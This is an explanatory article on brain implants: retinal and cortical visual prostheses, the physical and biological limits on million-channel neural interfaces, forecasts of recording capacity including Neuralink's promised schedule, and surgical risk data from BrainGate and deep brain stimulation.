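PRIMA, now owned by Science Corporation, has only 378 pixels on a chip two millimetres wide. It is for people with advanced macular degeneration, who have lost the centre of their vision. A camera on the user's glasses films the scene, and the glasses project it onto the chip in infrared light, which powers the pixels. In the main trial, 26 of the 32 people tested after a year could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart. The glasses can magnify the image, which partly makes up for the small number of pixels. In July 2026, Science Corporation received clearance to sell the implant in Europe (Landymore,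 2026, *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*).

Zheng and Meister called retinal implants "altogether unsuccessful" because every patient with one remained legally blind after decades of work. That judgment is now too harsh, since some people with the PRIMA implant can read letters they couldn't read before. But they see only a coarse, magnified patch, which is far from normal sight.

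### Implants in the visual cortex

People whose eyes or optic nerves are destroyed need an implant in the visual cortex, at the back of the head. Each electrode there can produce a phosphene, a small point of light that seems to hang in space.

The woman in the study by Fernández and colleagues was 57 and had been completely blind for 16 years. She had 96 electrodes in her cortex for six months, and 88 of them produced phosphenes. She also saw spontaneous flashes, as many blind people do, and took about two months to learn to tell them from the ones the electrodes produced.

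The main difficulty was combining points into pictures. When the researchers stimulated two electrodes at once, she usually saw one larger point instead of two. If they left more than a quarter of a second between the pulses, she saw two points about 90% of the time, even with neighbouring electrodes. Some patterns of up to 16 electrodes looked like letters, including L, C, V and O, and she could tell pairs of them apart more than 70% of the time. Many other patterns looked like nothing recognisable, and one produced an L that the researchers hadn't intended. An implant therefore can't copy a camera image onto the cortex pixel by pixel.

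More electrodes have helped in monkeys. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes monkeys that had 1,024 channels in the visual cortex and identified the direction of moving phosphenes with 70–80% accuracy.

The largest implant of this kind in a person is the ICVP, developed at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Its first two users received 400 and 512 electrodes, according to *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing*. In October 2026, surgeons in Chicago announced that a third user had received 544. In *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026), the team compares the result to looking through the holes of a colander. Users can't recognise faces or read, and they still need a cane or guide dog. The team hopes the implant will help with simpler visual tasks but has not yet tested it in daily life.

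Neuralink's planned visual implant, Blindsight, would also turn a camera's images into pulses in the visual cortex. In June 2025 Elon Musk expected the first one within six to 12 months, but AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* found no published report of a human implant by October 2026. On 3 December Musk said it was coming soon. American regulators gave the device "breakthrough" status in 2024, which speeds up their review but is not approval (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). Neuralink also hopes to help people blind from birth, which is a bigger step because their visual cortex has never processed visual input and may have taken on other functions.

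*The unexpected sight* describes a man who had been completely blind for more than three years when he joined a trial of cortical stimulation. After the trial began, he regained enough natural vision to read large words. One unusual case isn't enough to build a treatment on, but it shows that better vision after surgery doesn't always come through the implant's phosphenes, which matters when judging such trials.

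### Eighty-eight points and a million fibres

Dividing the optic nerve's million or so fibres among the woman's 88 working electrodes gives

1,000,000 ÷ 88 ≈ 11,000 fibres per point of light

If all 544 electrodes of the newest ICVP gave separate points, a million points would still be about 1,800 times as many. A million points would fill a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, while 544 would fill one of about 23 by 23. The points the woman saw also spanned less than four degrees of her visual field, about the width of two thumbs at arm's length.

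The gap in bits is larger still. Suppose each of her 88 points could be on or off independently, and the picture could change every quarter of a second:

88 × 4 = 352 bits per second

The optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits per second. Even 352 is an overestimate, because the points merged. In the best test of practical vision, the woman wore a camera and had to find a white square in one of four places on a screen. She was always right and, after practice, took 5.4 seconds. Picking one of four places conveys 2 bits, so she received about 0.4 bits per second. She spent some of that time moving her head and pointing, but a voice could have told her "upper left" in one second.

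Zheng and Meister draw this conclusion. They suggest having a computer describe the important parts of a scene aloud, which needs no surgery. Few methods are likely to do better at naming objects and people, and AI systems that describe images have made this approach much easier. It works less well for reaching towards a moving object, because the description arrives too late. The speech also competes with other things the person wants to hear.

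The number of channels alone doesn't explain why visual prostheses lag so far behind cochlear implants. A cochlear implant's 22 electrodes stand in for 30,000 fibres, about 1,400 per electrode, which is not much better than the ICVP's 1,800. But a listener can recover a sentence from only a few bands of sound, and a few points of light are much less useful to a viewer. Simulations reviewed by Fernández, Alfaro and González-López suggest that about 625 points would be enough for slow reading and navigation. However, simulations typically show sighted people neat, separate dots on a screen. Real phosphenes merge and appear in unexpected places, so the true requirement is probably higher.

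### Choosing which neurons to fire

Engineers can convey more information through existing electrodes by patterning the current. Splitting a pulse between two neighbouring electrodes puts the peak of the stimulation between them, and changing the split moves the peak. This adds positions but doesn't make the active region smaller, so hundreds of cells or more still fire together. Another method is to trace a shape one phosphene at a time. This keeps the points from merging, but it takes time, and a moving object may have changed position before the outline is complete.

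Light can select single cells, which electric current can't. In optogenetics, a virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into neurons, and a flash of light then makes them fire. Researchers can split a laser beam into many spots and aim each at one neuron. In 2019 a team at Stanford recorded which cells in a mouse's visual cortex responded to stripes at a particular angle, then used the laser to make about 20 of them fire. The mice behaved as if they had seen the stripes. Such systems can now stimulate tens to a few hundred chosen neurons at nearly the same time.

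That is very precise, but a person's primary visual cortex has well over a hundred million neurons. The equipment is also unsuitable for people. The mouse's head is clamped under a large microscope, and a glass window replaces part of its skull. Because tissue scatters light, the laser can only pick out single cells within about a millimetre of the surface, while human cortex is two to four millimetres thick. More light would reach deeper but would heat the brain. The method also requires permanent genetic changes to neurons, which carry the same risks as Merge Labs' reporters.

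The eye avoids several of these problems because it lets light in. In 2021 researchers reported that a blind man who had received a light-sensitive gene in one eye could locate and touch objects on a table while wearing goggles. The goggles lit up his retina without targeting individual cells.

### Why the senses are the easy case

Even with better stimulation tools, researchers would still need to know which neurons to stimulate. For the senses, they have a good first answer, because the brain's sensory areas form ordered maps. *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys* notes that a phosphene appears in a consistent place, which depends on the electrode's position in the visual cortex's map. Similarly, the place where a person feels an artificial touch depends on the electrode's position in the brain's map of the body.

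Researchers also know what sensation they are trying to produce. If an electrode should produce a light in the upper left, they can ask the person to point to the light and adjust the settings if it is elsewhere. The detailed map of which brain locations produce which sensations varies from person to person, so these adjustments take a long time even for touch and sight. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* explains that changing the strength and frequency of the pulses together can also have effects that can't be predicted from changing each one alone.

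No comparable map exists for a fact, a concept or a line of reasoning. Brain scans of people listening to stories show that words with related meanings tend to excite the same patches of cortex. But each patch contains many thousands of neurons and responds to many words, so stimulating a patch wouldn't single out one word. Recordings from single cells are more specific, and show that some neurons deep in the temporal lobe fire when a person sees a particular celebrity's face or reads that celebrity's name. However, neighbouring neurons may respond to something unrelated, and the arrangement differs from person to person.

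Suppose researchers want to write into someone's brain that ethanol boils at 78 degrees Celsius. They could look for the right pattern of neural firing by recording the person thinking of that fact, but only if the person already knows it. They could record someone else, but would then have to translate between two brains that learned about ethanol, boiling and temperature in different ways. Even the correct pattern might produce only a passing thought. To know the fact next week, the person would need lasting changes in the connections between neurons. Some experiments have used stimulation to strengthen memory, but helping the brain store what a person has just learned is much easier than supplying the content.

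Stimulation sometimes produces experiences more complex than a flash or a tingle. In the mid-twentieth century the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the temporal lobes of patients with epilepsy, and a small minority reported hearing music or reliving a scene. Penfield couldn't choose what they would experience, and there is no sign that the stimulation gave them knowledge they lacked.

Jiang is sceptical about uploading skills but leaves open whether an implant could write facts and concepts directly, which is sensible because no law of physics forbids it. One reason for optimism is that the brain can learn an unfamiliar code. In 2013 researchers connected an infrared detector to the touch cortex of rats, and with practice the rats used it to find sources of light they could not see. A person might likewise learn to attach meanings to arbitrary patterns of stimulation.

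*Playing the electric light orchestra* describes an early experiment in which six surface electrodes produced phosphenes arranged like braille dots, and a blind person read the letters with 73–85% accuracy. Braille can express any fact, so the implant did not need a map of how the brain represents concepts. But the user still had to read the letters one by one and work out what they meant, as a sighted person does with print. Ordinary reading already delivers about 20 bits per second to someone with healthy eyes, and no implant has yet put facts into a brain faster.

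## What stands in the way of a million connections?

The implants people use today have a few hundred to a few thousand electrodes. Neuralink's has 1,024 on 64 threads, and Paradromics' Connexus can have about 1,680 in four modules, according to Jeff Liu Lab's *Invasive Electrodes*. Some advocates of augmentation guess that a link would need a million or more connections to change how well a person thinks. A million is about a thousand times the number of electrodes Neuralink has implanted in any one person, but far fewer than the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cortex.

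### What a million channels would reach

If every channel picked up exactly one neuron, the share would be

1,000,000 ÷ 16,000,000,000 ≈ 0.006%

or one neuron in 16,000. Neuralink's 1,024 channels reach at best one in 16 million. But Hahn (2025) found that needle arrays of the kind T15 has recorded spikes on an average of 35.6% of their electrodes. The share fell by only 7% over implants lasting up to 7.6 years, so the arrays age well, but a million electrodes with that yield would give about 356,000 working channels.

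An electrode can also pick up several neurons, which pushes the number the other way. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, worked out how far this could go. A spike right next to the electrode is up to about 100 times as strong as the noise, and it shrinks by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 28 micrometres, or thousandths of a millimetre. It therefore sinks into the noise at

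28 × ln 100 ≈ 130 micrometres

Making the electrode ten times quieter extends its reach only to about 190 micrometres.

In mouse cortex, about 800 neurons lie within 130 micrometres of an electrode, far too many to tell apart. The spikes from the farther half are so faint that the electrode can convey at most 40,000 bits per second about them. Reporting the spikes of those 400 neurons to the nearest millisecond takes 400,000 bits per second, or about 20,000 with perfect compression, so the task is barely possible even in theory. Marblestone and colleagues put the practical limit at about 100 neurons per electrode, and current devices seldom separate more than three. At three neurons per electrode, a million electrodes would cover 3 million neurons, or 0.02% of the human cortex, compared with 0.6% at 100 per electrode.

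Those 3 million neurons could be a sparse sample of the whole cortex or nearly every neuron in one small patch. Human cortex has roughly 25,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so the patch would have the volume of a cube about 5 millimetres across. Scattering the electrodes damages the tissue much less than packing them together.

### Neurons killed for each neuron recorded

*Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) introduces the "butcher number", the ratio of neurons an implant destroys to neurons it records.

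The array behind the 2023 speech decoder that reached 62 words a minute, for example, had 128 needles, each 1.5 millimetres long with a cross-section of 6,400 square micrometres. Together they took up 1.23 cubic millimetres, which would otherwise hold 30,720 neurons at a density of 25,000 per cubic millimetre, while the array recorded 113 neurons at best.

30,720 ÷ 113 ≈ 272

This figure is rough because it doesn't account for the needles' taper or for neurons that die later. Around stiff implants, most neurons within 100 micrometres can eventually disappear. Kaszás and colleagues made the same calculation for about 30 devices.

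| Device | Neurons destroyed per neuron recorded |
|---|---|
| Flexible mesh injected through a glass tube, in animals | 1,400–2,200 |
| Needle arrays in people | 190–290 |
| Neuropixels silicon probes in people, during surgery | 6–9 |
| Neuralink's 2019 threads, in rats | 8.3 |
| Carbon fibres, in animals | 1.6–4.3 |
| Thinnest flexible threads, in animals | 1.5–2.3 |
| Needed to record nearly every neuron | below 0.05 |

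The injected mesh is very fine, but it does worst because the tube that delivers it can be more than half a millimetre wide.

Given the figures in the table, a million needles of the usual kind would not be feasible. Each destroys about 240 neurons, so a million would destroy 240 million. They also wouldn't fit, because at a spacing of 0.4 millimetres they would need 1,600 square centimetres of cortex. That is most of the cortical surface, about two-thirds of which is hidden in folds.

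Neuralink's 2019 design, which puts electrodes on thin threads, destroyed about four neurons per electrode in rats and would destroy about one in human cortex, where neurons are sparser. At those rates, a million electrodes would destroy one to four million neurons. An untreated major stroke kills that many in at most about two minutes, though the losses from the threads would be scattered. The threads would also cut blood vessels and long nerve fibres, which the butcher number doesn't include. Still, the number is a much stronger argument against recording every neuron than against recording a million of them.

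Packing electrodes densely can seriously damage brain tissue. In the densest array in the review, researchers placed 1,024 electrodes in about one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and recorded 987 neurons. The array destroyed at least 4% of the tissue and recorded only 5–10% of the active cells. A million electrodes at that density would fill about a cubic centimetre. Recording the remaining cells would take several times as many threads and do more damage.

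### Why not make the needles thinner?

A needle has to push through tissue without buckling, but its stiffness is proportional to the fourth power of its diameter, so thin needles buckle easily. Kaszás and colleagues calculate that recording every neuron with single-electrode needles, while displacing no more than 1% of the tissue, requires needles 0.6 micrometres thick. The thinnest needle that can enter the cortex unaided is about 5 micrometres thick.

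(5 ÷ 0.6)⁴ ≈ 4,800

The ideal needle would be about 4,800 times less stiff than the thinnest one that works. Putting many electrodes on each needle raises the target thickness to about 4.6 micrometres, which is close to the thinnest that works, but only for needles about a millimetre long.

Flexible threads can be much thinner because they are pushed in by a separate tool, usually a stiff wire that the surgeon or robot then pulls out. In the dense mouse array, each thread was 1 micrometre thick and 25 wide, and the wire that carried it was 25 micrometres across. The wire did most of the damage because its cross-section was 20 times the thread's.

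Other researchers think stiff needles could still work. In a 2019 paper in *Neuron*, David Kleinfeld and colleagues examined the mechanics, electrical noise and heat, and concluded that thin diamond needles studded with electrodes could record from all or most neurons in the cortex of rodents and small primates. UC San Diego's *Wired to Think* quotes one of them, the physicist Partha Mitra, as saying that the plan breaks no principle of physics.

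Kaszás and colleagues mostly dispute the biology. They cite an experiment with 16 carbon fibres, each 7 micrometres thick and set 80 micrometres apart, in which the tissue reaction left enough scarring for researchers to find the fibres' tracks later. They infer that thousands of needles would provoke severe inflammation. This is plausible, but it extrapolates from a handful of fibres, and they acknowledge that the effect of many small fibres needs more study. Neither side has tested a dense array at scale, and a human cortex is much thicker than a mouse's.

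The disputed part matters less for a million channels than it seems. Marblestone and colleagues also limited displaced volume to 1% of the brain, which they called a first guess. In a human, that is 12 cubic centimetres. A million of the old needles would displace 9.6 cubic centimetres, so even they would meet the limit. This mostly shows that an average over the whole brain is a poor guide to local harm.

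### Heat

Brain tissue can warm by about 2 °C for some hours without severe damage. Common guidelines for long-term implants allow the same 2 °C rise and limit the heat leaving the device to 40 milliwatts per square centimetre of its surface. By 2013, one implant with only 96 channels had come close to that heat limit.

Every channel needs an amplifier, because a spike measures some tens or hundreds of microvolts while digital circuits work at around one volt. Quieter amplifiers draw more current: halving the noise takes four times as much. By Marblestone and colleagues' calculation, an ideal amplifier with 10 microvolts of noise uses 0.06 microwatts, and practical ones use six to ten times that. An early wireless implant used 2.5 microwatts per channel in all. For a million channels, that comes to

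1,000,000 × 2.5 microwatts = 2.5 watts

which is a sixth of what the brain itself uses. At 40 milliwatts per square centimetre, the device would need a surface of 62.5 square centimetres, slightly more than a playing card. Spread over the head, that is conceivable. A disc 23 millimetres across and 8 thick, the size Neuralink showed in 2020, has about 14 square centimetres of surface and could safely give off 0.56 watts. That leaves 0.56 microwatts per channel, about enough for the amplifiers and nothing else.

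The power figures date from 2013, and chips have improved since. But Marblestone and colleagues had already noted that the supply voltage of ordinary chips had stayed near one volt since about 2005, and they expected lower voltages to cut power use by a factor of three to ten at most. Heat therefore limits how small a million-channel implant can be more than whether it can be built.

### Two hundred billion bits per second

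The single-implant calculation at the start scales directly:

1,000,000 × 20,000 × 10 = 200 billion bits per second

As with the present implant, hardly any of this data has to leave the head, because a cortical neuron that fires five times a second is silent in 995 of every 1,000 milliseconds. The table assumes one such neuron per channel.

| What the implant sends | Bits per second | Reduction |
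|---|---|---|
| Every voltage sample | 200 billion | – |
| One bit per channel per millisecond | 1 billion | 200-fold |
| A 20-bit label for each spike | 100 million | 2,000-fold |
| Theoretical minimum, if neurons fire independently | 45 million | 4,400-fold |

Twenty bits are enough to name one channel in a million, so every millisecond the implant could simply list the channels that had just spiked. The minimum comes from the entropy formula. With a probability *p* of 0.005 that a neuron fires in a given millisecond, each millisecond carries

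−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) ≈ 0.045 bits

The difference matters because sending data takes energy. Radio tags on shop goods used about 78 trillionths of a joule per bit in 2013, for computing and sending combined. At that rate, transmitting every sample would take nearly 16 watts, about as much as the whole brain uses, while transmitting only the spike labels would take 8 milliwatts.

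Radio capacity gives the same answer. A channel with bandwidth *B*, here meaning its range of frequencies, can carry at most

*B* log₂ (1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second

where *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. With a billion cycles per second of bandwidth, sending every sample would require a ratio of 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, which no transmitter will ever reach. Sending the spike labels would work even if the signal were weaker than the noise.

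On-chip spike detection permanently discards data, so software outside the head can no longer use the shapes of spikes to separate two neurons on one electrode. A decoder like T15's also needs more than spike labels, and sending its two numbers per channel at ten bits each would bring the total back to a billion bits per second. That is a lot of data for a small implant to send, but a wired connection or a short link through the scalp could carry it. Engineers have come closer to solving the data rate than any of the other limits.

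### Wires, boxes and hours of surgery

Each electrode needs a path to an amplifier, and amplifiers are bigger than electrodes. Many probes get round this by having more electrodes than channels. The first Neuropixels probe has 960 electrodes on a strip of silicon 10 millimetres long, 70 micrometres wide and 24 micrometres thick. Musacchio (2026) explains in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* that such a probe records from hundreds of sites at once and switches between the rest. Two newer probes in one mouse gave access to more than 6,000 sites, but not all at once. A reported electrode count can therefore be many times the number of channels.

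Very many electrodes can record at once when the tissue is flat. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* (2017) reports spikes on 34,187 electrodes at once, from a piece of mouse retina laid on a chip. Neighbouring electrodes picked up the same cells, so the number of neurons was smaller. In a living brain the neurons lie at different depths, and the count drops. Paradromics and its partners built a bundle of 30,000 microwires, but the most neurons they separated was 791, from a smaller set of 1,300 electrodes in a rat.

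Packaging is another obstacle. Neuralink's 2019 system fitted the electronics for 3,072 channels into a box measuring 23 by 18.5 by 2 millimetres. A million channels would take 326 of these boxes, with a total volume of 277 cubic centimetres, nearly a quarter of the volume of the brain. The electronics would have to shrink about a hundredfold to fit comfortably in the skull, and their case would have to keep out salty fluid for decades while letting a very large number of wires through.

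Then someone has to put the electrodes in. The 2019 robot could insert six threads, or 192 electrodes, a minute.

1,000,000 ÷ 192 ≈ 5,200 minutes, or 87 hours

Neuralink has since said that its newer robot needs about 1.5 seconds per thread. With 16 electrodes on each thread, as in its present implant, a million electrodes would still take 26 hours of continuous insertion. More electrodes per thread, several robots or several operations would shorten this.

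However, Kaszás and colleagues cite experiments in which very slow insertion, below about 2 micrometres a second, seemed to spare small blood vessels and reduce scarring. At that speed, inserting a thread 1.5 millimetres deep takes over 12 minutes. Inserting 62,500 threads one at a time would take about a year and a half, so slow insertion is practical only if many threads go in together. Healthy people would also have to consider how so many threads would change the surgery's other risks, such as bleeding, infection and threads that move.

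### Ten doublings

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from five decades and plotted the largest number of neurons recorded at once. The number had doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. They predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and Musacchio finds that this has largely come true, since laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands.

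Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) notes that Stevenson had already revised the figure to six years, and gets 4.5 years from much the same data with a statistical model that gives more weight to the large recent numbers. A model in which the doubling time shrinks as the field progresses gives a current value of 3.6 years. Stevenson then redid the analysis and got 4.5 to 5.6 years. His running tally, Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about seven years.

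The forecast depends on these differences. Going from a thousand neurons to a million takes ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The table starts from 1,000 neurons in 2026, with each doubling time held constant.

| Doubling time | Ten doublings take | A million neurons in |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years (Stevenson and Kording) | 74 years | 2100 |
| 6 years (Stevenson's revision) | 60 years | 2086 |
| 4.5 years (xcorr's simpler model) | 45 years | 2071 |
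| 3.6 years (xcorr's accelerating model) | 36 years | 2062 |
| 2 years (recording with light) | 20 years | 2046 |

The starting number matters far less than the doubling time. Beginning with 3,000 neurons would save 1.6 doublings, which is 12 years at the slowest rate and 6 years if the doubling time is 3.6 years. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, as the accelerating model assumes, the projected date moves up to 2045. But past acceleration may not continue, and several curves fit the same data.

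The trend also describes the best laboratory recordings, mostly in animals. Human implants went from 96 electrodes in a 2006 study to 1,024 in Neuralink's 2024 implant, doubling about every 5.3 years. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but at that pace human implants would reach a million electrodes in about 2077.

Recording with light has grown fastest because it uses cheap camera and telecommunications parts. By 2022 one microscope could in principle record up to a million neurons, according to *Multiregion neuronal activity*, but only about twice a second. That is far too slow to detect single spikes, so the microscope records only a slow trace of each cell's activity. The neurons also need an added gene or dye that makes them glow. Recording a million neurons this way wouldn't give a person a fast link, even though it would count towards the trend in the number of neurons recorded.

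Adding electrodes also seems to bring diminishing gains. Hahn found that the quality of decoded movement rises with the logarithm of the number of electrodes. If that held up to a million electrodes, going from a thousand to a million would add only as much as going from one to a thousand. The rule comes from small arrays and a single kind of task, so it is weak evidence about what electrodes in other parts of the brain might add. Three of the 14 arrays in the study already scored above 4.5, compared with 6.29 for an able-bodied person using a mouse, so there isn't much left to gain in cursor control.

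### What Neuralink has promised

Neuralink plans to increase channel counts much faster than any of these trends. In June 2025 it presented a schedule of 3,000 channels per implant in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and more than 25,000 in 2028. Starting from 1,024 in 2025, this means doubling about every eight months. If the company met this schedule and then kept up the same pace, it would reach a million channels in about 2032.

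Neuralink's record gives reason for doubt. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a fan-run list that goes up to January 2026, shows 19 people with one 1,024-channel implant each. The company had already described an array of 3,072 electrodes in a rat in 2019, so the 3,000-channel target isn't new. That system sent its data through a cable. Turning it into a sealed wireless device for people took five years and reduced the number of channels by two-thirds.

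The number of patients has lagged too. In plans it had shown investors by 2023, Neuralink projected 11 implants in 2024 and 27 in 2025, but ElonX counts 3 and 16. Neuralink also projected a total of 117 people by the end of 2026, and by November it had passed 30. This is still fast growth for brain surgery, and regulators partly control the pace. But when Neuralink gives a date for reaching a number of channels, it is safer to assume a delay of some years.

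### Films that lie on the brain

A film on the surface of the cortex kills almost no neurons, so its makers can add electrodes freely. In December 2025, a team led by Kenneth Shepard of Columbia University described a chip called BISC. It is 50 micrometres thick, bends to follow the brain, has 65,536 electrodes and can record from 1,024 of them at once. Its radio sends 100 million bits per second, the rate needed to send spike labels from a million channels. The team tested it in pigs and monkeys.

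This device is the clearest sign of what has changed since 2013, because it puts electrodes, amplifiers and radio on one thin chip. Fifteen more chips would bring the number of electrodes to a million, but the number of useful signals would rise much less. The electrodes are less than 30 micrometres apart, and patterns that fine fade almost completely before they reach the surface, so neighbouring electrodes record nearly the same thing. Films can occasionally pick up spikes from cells near the surface, but not from the deeper layers, which send the cortex's commands to the rest of the body.

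### Thousands of tiny implants

Another option is to scatter small independent implants through the brain, which would avoid long wires. Marblestone and colleagues found that radio is a poor way for such implants to communicate. Antennas need to be about a wavelength apart to work as separate channels, and the wavelength at 10 gigahertz is 3 centimetres, so thousands of implants would have to share one channel. According to UC San Diego, Kleinfeld's group also rejected a dense array of "nanoradios" as physically unfeasible.

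Supplying power is just as difficult. One early implant, measuring 0.25 mm by just under 0.5 mm, used only 10 microwatts for its four channels. But the transmitter that powered it from a millimetre away had to emit 50 milliwatts, 5,000 times as much. The heat from those radio waves was the limiting factor.

Ultrasound and infrared light seemed better in theory. Ultrasound at 10 million cycles a second has a wavelength of 0.15 millimetres, so implants could sit close together and still have separate channels. Infrared light scatters so much in tissue that signals from different places arrive by different paths, and a receiver can be trained to tell these signals apart.

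Experiments since then partly bear this out. In 2021 researchers at Brown University placed 48 radio-powered chips the size of salt grains on a rat's brain and recorded from them together. They calculated that their design could handle up to 770, a useful number but far short of a million. In 2025 a group at Cornell University reported an implant about 0.3 millimetres long that runs on light, sends its data back as infrared pulses, and worked in mice for more than a year. A million of these would take up less than a cubic centimetre, so space isn't the obstacle. But someone would have to place each one beside the right cells, and light strong enough to power it reaches only the outer part of a human brain.

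### Growing the connections

Kaszás and colleagues conclude that pushing anything solid into the brain won't lead to complete recording, and that fine fibres should grow in instead. Living neurons already grow output fibres that can be thinner than any needle, find their way between blood vessels and make their own connections.

The oldest device of this kind, the neurotrophic electrode, was a small cone containing a substance that attracts nerve fibres. Wires inside the cone recorded signals from the fibres that grew into it, and one patient controlled a computer with the device years after surgery. Results varied widely between patients, partly because the fibres grew in differently each time, and American regulators eventually withdrew permission for further implants.

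Newer designs include living neurons. One group grows neurons inside a thin tube and implants it, hoping that the cells at the deep end will connect with the brain and pass signals up to the surface, where electronics could read them. A month after implantation in rodents, the neurons were alive and had grown fibres into the surrounding tissue. The researchers have not yet shown that the tube relays the activity of particular cortical neurons.

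Science Corporation, which owns the PRIMA eye implant, has gone further in sending signals from device to brain. Its researchers put light-sensitive neurons into tiny wells on a flat scaffold and laid the scaffold on the brains of mice. The neurons survived for weeks and formed connections, and the mice learned to perform tasks in response to light shone on the graft. This is good evidence that a brain can use signals from added cells. Each neuron can form thousands of connections, so a graft of a few hundred neurons could in principle form more than a million connections without needles in the brain.

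All the connections of one neuron carry the same spikes, so those million connections would provide fewer than a million channels. No one can yet control which cells the new fibres reach or keep the pattern of connections stable over the years. Kaszás and colleagues think we are probably several decades away from understanding growth well enough to engineer it.

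## What would surgery ask of a healthy person?

Until engineers learn to grow the connections, a surgeon has to open the skull to insert electrodes. In Neuralink's usual operation, the surgeon cuts the scalp above the motor cortex, removes a disc of bone the size of a large coin, and opens the dura beneath it. A robot inserts the electrode threads, the implant fills the hole in the bone, and the surgeon closes the skin over it. Neuralink's first two patients went home the next day.

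In the BrainGate trials, the surgeon lays a 4-millimetre-wide array of needles on the cortex and pushes it in with an air-powered tool, then screws the socket for its wires to the skull. The operation can cause bleeding, infection or seizures.

### Fourteen people over seventeen years

The best direct evidence on safety is *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023). It covers 12,203 days of follow-up in 14 people with paralysis who received implants between 2004 and 2021. The participants had 342 medical problems, most of them common in paralysed people, such as urinary infections. The researchers linked 68 to the device or the surgery, six of them serious. About half of the 68 were skin complaints around the wound or the socket. The implant caused no deaths, no infections inside the skull and no permanent increase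 in anyone's disability.

Even so, some of the problems were frightening. Two men with earlier head injuries had seizures four days after surgery, and participants in the trial now take medicine for a week to prevent them. A third man had used his implant for over 18 months when his family found him unresponsive, in a continuous seizure that doctors could not stop until his fourth day in hospital. They never found the cause, though the seizure began in a different part of the brain from the array. A fourth man, who had stopped taking blood thinners for the operation, developed a clot in his lungs.

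Fourteen people are too few to reveal rare harms. If a complication happens to none of *n* people, the true risk could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 14 people, the upper limit is 19%. In January 2026, when Neuralink had 21 participants, the company claimed a record of "zero serious device-related adverse events", according to Radio USA. The same formula gives an upper limit of 13% for that group. Showing that a complication affects fewer than one person in a thousand would take about 3,000 operations with no cases.

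### Deep brain stimulation as a guide

Studies of deep brain stimulation cover many more patients. Surgeons push one or two electrode leads several centimetres into the brain, usually to treat Parkinson's disease, and connect them to a battery under the skin of the chest. *Deep Brain Stimulation* lists two reviews of the results, one by Rasiah and colleagues covering 21,261 patients and one by Bullard and colleagues covering 34,089.

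| Complication | Rasiah and colleagues | Bullard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Bleeding in the brain | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Misplaced lead | 3.3% | – |
| Broken lead | – | 2.6% |
| Further surgery to correct the system | 4.9% | – |

Many of the bleeds do no lasting damage. *Cerebral Intraparenchymal Hemorrhage due to Implantation of Electrodes for Deep Brain Stimulation* reports bleeding in 2–5% of patients, permanent harm from it in no more than 1.7%, and death in no more than 0.2%. *Deep brain stimulation for the treatment of substance use disorders* reports permanent harm from the surgery as a whole in about 1%.

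The surgery has also become safer. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Movement Disorders in Spain* (Gómez-Mayordomo, Zamorano-León and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,883 hospital admissions for implantation. Deaths in hospital fell from 0.82% in 2002–2007 to 0.05% in 2014–2019, or one death in 2,006 admissions. The records end at discharge, so they miss later complications. *Towards unambiguous reporting of complications related to deep brain stimulation surgery* followed 123 patients for an average of 4.7 years, and 18 had a problem with the surgery or the hardware.

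These rates may overstate the danger to a healthy 30-year-old. The Spanish patients were 59 on average, and *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* notes that people with Parkinson's tend to have more vascular disease than younger patients. The leads are also thicker than Neuralink's threads and go far deeper. But Neuralink inserts 64 threads instead of one or two leads, and in deep brain stimulation the risk of bleeding rises with the number of times the surgeon enters the brain. A 1% risk of permanent harm is a reasonable starting estimate for a cortical implant, but the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

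### How implants age

Tissue grows around an implant, and body fluids degrade its materials. Tu describes a study of 980 electrodes that surgeons had removed from three people after 2.6 to 5.8 years. The coatings, insulation and tips all showed damage, but electrical tests reliably detected the damage only in some materials. A doctor therefore can't always tell an implant's condition from its signal.

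An implant's signal doesn't necessarily fail with age, since Hahn's needle arrays lost few working electrodes over the years. Accidents can do more harm. One early BrainGate participant lost signals when connections inside the socket failed, and engineers repaired them with conductive glue. Another lost signals after caregivers knocked the socket against a headboard while moving the participant into bed. Much of the signal returned within a month, but it varied more from day to day.

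The longest home use so far was by a woman in the Netherlands with ALS, who used a surface implant for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control then became unreliable, and she stopped using the implant seven and a half years after surgery. The engineers found no fault in the device, and changes in her brain from ALS may have been responsible. A healthy person of 30 would want an implant to work for five decades, and no one has tested one for that long.

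### When the threads moved

Flexible threads cause less damage than stiff needles, but they can slip out. According to Popular Science's 2024 article *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*, Noland Arbaugh said that about 85% of his threads had come loose. He asked whether surgeons could remove, repair or replace the implant, but Neuralink's medical team said they would rather avoid another brain operation and collect more information.

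Neuralink instead reversed the fall in his cursor score with new software that responded better to the combined activity of groups of neurons. This worked because controlling a cursor takes so little information that a few electrodes were enough. If an augmentation implant needed most of its channels, software could not make up for losing them in this way.

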